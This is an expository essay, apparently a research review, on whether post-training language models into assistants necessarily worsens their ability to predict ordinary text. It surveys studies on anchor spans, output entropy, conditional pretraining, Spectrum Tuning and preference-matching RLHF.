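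Li and colleagues put this in terms of reinforcement learning. An agent that fully controls what happens next can choose the outcome with the highest reward. If chance decides, the agent gets an average reward, which can't exceed the highest one. With three continuations whose rewards are 1, 0.6 and 0.2, an agent gets 1 by choosing the best and an average of 0.6 by picking at random. In a language model, the randomness comes from the model's own sampling, so post-training can raise the reward by making the model more certain of what it will write. Certainty also makes planning easier. An answer with ten undecided points and three options at each has 59,049 possible versions, and a model that has settled most of the points in advance has far fewer to prepare for.

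If the argument is right, post-trained models should steer towards stretches of text that they can reliably reach and have earned high rewards before. Li and colleagues call these stretches anchor spans. They looked for anchor spans by sampling 100 answers to each of 80 short prompts from Llama 2 base and chat models. They used nucleus sampling, which picks each token from the most probable options that together make up a set share of the probability. They set this share at 90% for the chat models and 70% for the base models so that both produced a similar variety of short phrases.

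The chat models still repeated much longer passages. On average, the most common sequence of ten tokens appeared in about 60% of the answers to a prompt, and a quarter of the answers shared a sequence of 25 tokens, which is about a sentence. Li and colleagues also lined up the answers with software that biologists use to compare DNA sequences. Nearly all the chat-model answers to a question about Python and JavaScript contained the same long phrases in the same order, with different text in between, while the base model's answers did not share this structure.

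A newer experiment supports the idea that assistants plan. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) gave models open-ended prompts, such as a request to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. Across 50 attempts at each of eight prompts, the post-trained model chose from a much narrower range of topics than the base model. The researchers then wrote the first few words of the reply themselves, on a topic they had chosen, such as haggis. The post-trained model was less certain about the rest of the reply than when the prompt had asked for that topic, while the base model was more certain. The post-trained model had apparently chosen a topic before writing its first token.

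These results show that assistants make their own text predictable, but they don't show that a good assistant has to use the same plan every time. A model could pick one of 100 outlines at random and then follow it closely. The choice would add about 6.6 bits (log2 100) of uncertainty to the whole answer, and the rest could be as predictable as before. The repetition across answers may result from training on rewards, which favours the best-scoring outline even if the next one is almost as good.

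### Acting in a chat, predicting in a document

The planning argument also applies only to text that the model writes. When a model scores a news article, someone else has already chosen every token, so overconfident predictions have no benefit. The model could make nearly certain predictions when writing its own replies and still give calibrated probabilities for documents, provided the context shows which kind of text it is predicting.

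Post-trained models already make part of this switch. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured the entropy of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct's next-token predictions and found a median of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web text without a chat template. This shows that a model can be very certain in one setting without being so everywhere, although high entropy on web text doesn't mean its predictions there are accurate.

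Li and colleagues themselves claim a trade-off is necessary only if the model's capacity is fixed. A model with enough capacity could learn both tasks, which would conflict only where the context is ambiguous.

The number of extra bits caused by ambiguity is easy to calculate in a simple case. The line "How do I get red wine out of a carpet?" could be the title of a web article or a message to an assistant. Suppose the base model gives the article a probability of 95% and the chat 5%, the two kinds of continuation never overlap, and post-training changes only these two probabilities. If the assistant gives the article a probability of w, encoding the article takes log2(0.95/w) more bits than with the base model.

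| Probability of an article | Chance of replying as an assistant | Extra bits if the text is an article |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 80% | 2.2 |
| 1% | 99% | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 9.9 |

This is a real conflict, since the same probability determines both how reliably the model acts as an assistant and how well it predicts the article. But it adds bits only once per document. In the last row, it adds about 0.01 bits per byte to a 1,000-byte article, much less than most assistants lose. A chat template, or any other clear sign of what the text is, would remove even that increase.

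In practice, the two roles get mixed up even when the context is clear. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) adapts a test that Marks and colleagues used on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the test, a user flips a coin to choose between a harmless task and a harmful one. The user's message breaks off just before the result, so the model has to predict whether the user will type "heads" or "tails".

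Base models gave the two results of the coin flip nearly equal probability, apart from a mild bias in the largest Qwen model. Most post-trained models gave a higher probability to whichever result led to the harmless task, with or without a chat template. For Qwen2.5-14B, the harmless result had an average probability of 83%. If the coin is fair, that bias adds at least 0.42 bits to the encoding of each flip. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average was 54%, which adds at least 0.004 bits.

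The assistant's preferences can affect its predictions of what other people write. Fine-tuning could even reverse the bias without training on user messages. After training on risky financial advice, Llama 3.1 8B favoured the result that led to the harmful task.

Post-training doesn't always cause the bias. Nguyen tested checkpoints of two 32-billion-parameter Olmo models. The Instruct model acquired the bias during DPO, but the Think model never acquired it, despite going through the same types of training. Nguyen attributes the difference to the preference data, which compared chat responses for the Instruct model and reasoning for the Think model. In Asvin G. and Lindsey's tests of Olmo 3 32B, the model was especially certain about its own text after SFT, but only when that text was in the assistant's turn. After DPO, this certainty extended to its own text without a chat template. Different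 preference data might therefore prevent some of the damage.

### Does more training settle it?

Li and colleagues found higher losses even on conversations. This is limited evidence that the trade-off is necessary, because other people and models wrote those conversations, and an assistant is most likely to predict its own style of reply in a chat. The higher losses on news and scientific papers are harder to explain by this tendency.

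The losses are also uneven. *BehaviorBox* (2025) searched for types of text on which one model consistently predicts better than another. Llama 2 7B Chat's overall perplexity was more than 4 points higher than its base model's, yet it did better on 17 of the 26 types found. The chat model was better at some features of narrative style and web markup, while the base model was better at source credits and archival formatting. The count isn't weighted by how common each type is, so it doesn't contradict the higher average loss. But it suggests that post-training changes which text a model predicts well, since a general loss of predictive ability would have shown up in nearly every type.

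The gap to the base models remained in Li and colleagues' retraining test, which is still good evidence that the damage is more than superficial. The test doesn't show that the damage was unavoidable. Replaying pretraining text during fine-tuning prevented much of the damage in Bethune and colleagues' small models. Fine-tuning can also improve prediction when it rewards accurate predictions, as Centaur's better predictions of human choices show.

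Learning to predict can even help a model act. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to predict how a computer environment would respond to its commands. On tasks in a command-line terminal, the share of correct predictions in the model's reasoning rose from 69.9% to 78.3%, and the paper credits this for the model's better performance as an agent. Predictions counted as correct if they matched the response in meaning, so these figures don't measure how much probability the model assigned to the exact text. Still, an agent benefits from accurate predictions of what it doesn't control, and the planning argument gives it a reason to reduce uncertainty only about its own actions.

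### Attempts to have both in one model

An early study, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023), compared five ways to train on human preferences during pretraining rather than afterwards, using models with 124 million parameters. The most successful, conditional training, puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence, based on an automatic classifier's score. The model learns to predict both kinds of sentence, and the user supplies the "good" marker when generating text.

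In principle, the markers needn't make prediction any worse. The model's probability for an unmarked sentence x is

P(x) = P(good) P(x | good) + P(bad) P(x | bad)

Suppose 5% of sentences are bad, and an insulting sentence takes 40 bits to encode after the "bad" marker and 60 after the "good" one. A model that always uses the "good" marker needs 60 bits. If it instead averages the sentence's probability under both markers, weighted by how common each is, it needs 40 + log2(1/0.05), or 44.3 bits, the same as a base model with the same knowledge. This takes extra computation, because the model has to score the text under both markers.

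Conditional training reduced the average toxicity score of generated text from 0.0141 to 0.0011. To check general ability, Korbak and colleagues measured how many extra bits their models needed to encode 4,096 short passages written by GPT-3, a base model. Conditional training gave the best balance between low toxicity and few extra bits. Models trained this way were also slightly more accurate on Lambada than ordinarily pretrained ones. In a separate experiment with Python code, where the markers reflected coding style, conditionally trained models did worse than ordinary ones on programming problems.

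Conditional training also worked better when it was used from the start of pretraining. It reduced personal information in generated text to 0.0013 items per character, compared with 0.0018 for a model that switched to it halfway through. This suggests that a developer could get good behaviour with less disruptive post-training. But the models were small text generators, not assistants, and passages by GPT-3 are only a stand-in for human documents.

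A more recent method changes post-training instead. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) collected more than 90 tasks with many valid outputs, such as one person's survey answers, poems in a given form, or random draws from a distribution. They trained models on some of these tasks and kept the rest for testing. Each training example contains a description of the task followed by several outputs in random order, and the loss counts only the outputs. The model can't predict exactly which output will come next, so it gets the lowest loss by learning how common each one is, and it can refine its estimate as more outputs appear in the example.

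Spectrum Tuning was applied to Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, then tested on tasks from different sources than the training tasks. On multiple-choice tasks, it lowered the loss relative to the base model in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. For Gemma's predictions of individual answers to the World Values Survey, the loss was 1.50 for the base model, 4.10 for the standard assistant and 1.36 after Spectrum Tuning. On written text, such as people's opinions and chatbot prompts, Spectrum Tuning tied with the base models in 28 comparisons, did better in 4 and did worse in 1.

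It also made the models more useful without examples in the prompt. On tasks with many correct answers, they gave an average of 36.7 different correct answers in 100 attempts, compared with 5.8 for base models and 11.7 for standard assistants.

In one of their control experiments, they applied Spectrum Tuning to the standard assistants instead of the base models. The assistants' average loss on written text fell from about 30% above the base models' level to about 5% above it. On multiple-choice tasks, their loss fell below the base models' level. About 39,000 training sequences were therefore enough to undo most of the extra loss on these tasks, though articles and novels might respond differently.

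Spectrum Tuning doesn't produce a full replacement for an assistant. On general benchmarks, the tuned models did about as well as their base models and worse than standard assistants. In a chat test with human judges, the tuned models often missed requirements such as a length limit. Sorensen and colleagues leave open the possibility that the two goals need separate models, because giving the single best answer may conflict too much with matching a distribution.

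Matching a distribution helps with text prediction only if it is the distribution of the text being predicted. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces a form of RLHF that matches how often people prefer each response. Suppose a base model suggests coffee 90% of the time and tea 10%, as people do in writing, but people asked to choose between the two answers prefer coffee 70% of the time. With a KL penalty of strength 1, standard RLHF multiplies the two sets of probabilities and rescales them, which gives about 95% and 5%. The new method gives 70% and 30%, which matches people's preferences but is further from how they write.

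The new method represents people's preferences correctly but predicts their writing less well. Encoding text that follows the original 90/10 split takes 0.17 extra bits per choice with the new method's probabilities, compared with 0.04 with standard RLHF's. In Xiao and colleagues' main comparison on Llama 2 7B, the new method reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57. The model's perplexity on its own answers, which measures how varied they are rather than how well the model predicts documents, rose from 4.82 to 5.64.

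### Three senses of "unavoidable"

People who call the decline in text prediction unavoidable may mean that no model could avoid it, even in principle, that a model of a given size and training budget can't, or that companies have no reason to prevent it. The evidence differs for each claim.

In principle, most of the loss in text prediction is avoidable. *Activated LoRA* (2025) describes a low-rank correction that switches on only after a chosen point in the text. The unmodified base model processes everything before that point, so the predictions there don't change. The method is meant to save computation by reusing the base model's work, but it also lets one system score a document exactly as the base model would and then answer questions about it.

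Two small losses would remain. An ambiguous opening can add a few bits, as in the carpet example. Safety can also conflict with prediction, because a model that gives realistic probabilities to harmful documents can also generate them. Suppose one document in a thousand is harmful and the developer makes all such documents a thousand times less likely. Each of them then takes 10 more bits to encode, but the average over all documents rises by only 0.01 bits. Refusing to produce harmful text therefore can't account for losses of dozens of bits on ordinary news stories.

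For a given model size and training budget, post-training probably makes text prediction somewhat worse, because parameters that support the assistant's behavior can't always predict text equally well. The effect may be very small. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* estimates that policy-gradient training extracts roughly one bit of information per episode. At that rate, InstructGPT's 256,000 episodes provided about 32 kilobytes, while the weights of a 175-billion-parameter model take up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each. SFT examples contain more information, and training may not use the spare capacity, but storage space is clearly not the main limit.

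If lack of capacity were the main cause, larger models should also lose less. Bethune and colleagues did find this in models of up to 1.27 billion parameters. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that losses on benchmarks tend to shrink with size. However, it lists the drop on Lambada, the test closest to text prediction, as independent of size. The coin-flip bias Nguyen found mostly grew with size, and Yuan and colleagues found larger losses in newer models. This pattern fits a side effect of training better than a lack of capacity.

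Nobody has measured how little post-training could worsen a modern assistant's text prediction. Researchers could post-train the same base model many times with different amounts of replay, then plot helpfulness and safety against bits per byte on new documents. Among the models with full assistant performance, the smallest increase in bits per byte over the base model would be an upper limit on the unavoidable increase. Repeating this at several model sizes would show whether capacity matters. The nearly unchanged losses of the Code Llama Instruct models suggest that the minimum could be close to zero, although those models are old and their instruction training was probably much lighter than today's.

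The cost will probably persist under current commercial practice, because developers sell assistants and few customers would notice a rise in log loss on novels. The usual training objective reflects this focus on assistants. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes an SFT loss for the Instruct version of Mellum 2 that counts only the assistant's turns. Tice and colleagues observe that developers are more likely to adopt safety methods that are simple to add and don't reduce general capabilities. By that standard, developers would have little reason to adopt a method that protected only plain-text likelihood.

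The obstacle is incentives more than money. Replay cost little for InstructGPT compared with pretraining, though it would cost more for current models, which have much longer post-training. OpenAI accepted the cost because replay restored benchmark scores. A developer whose customers simulate people or compress data would have a similar reason to protect likelihood. Offering those customers the base model would be cheaper, but that model lacks the assistant's safety training. Sorensen and colleagues raise this as an open problem for companies that keep their base models private.
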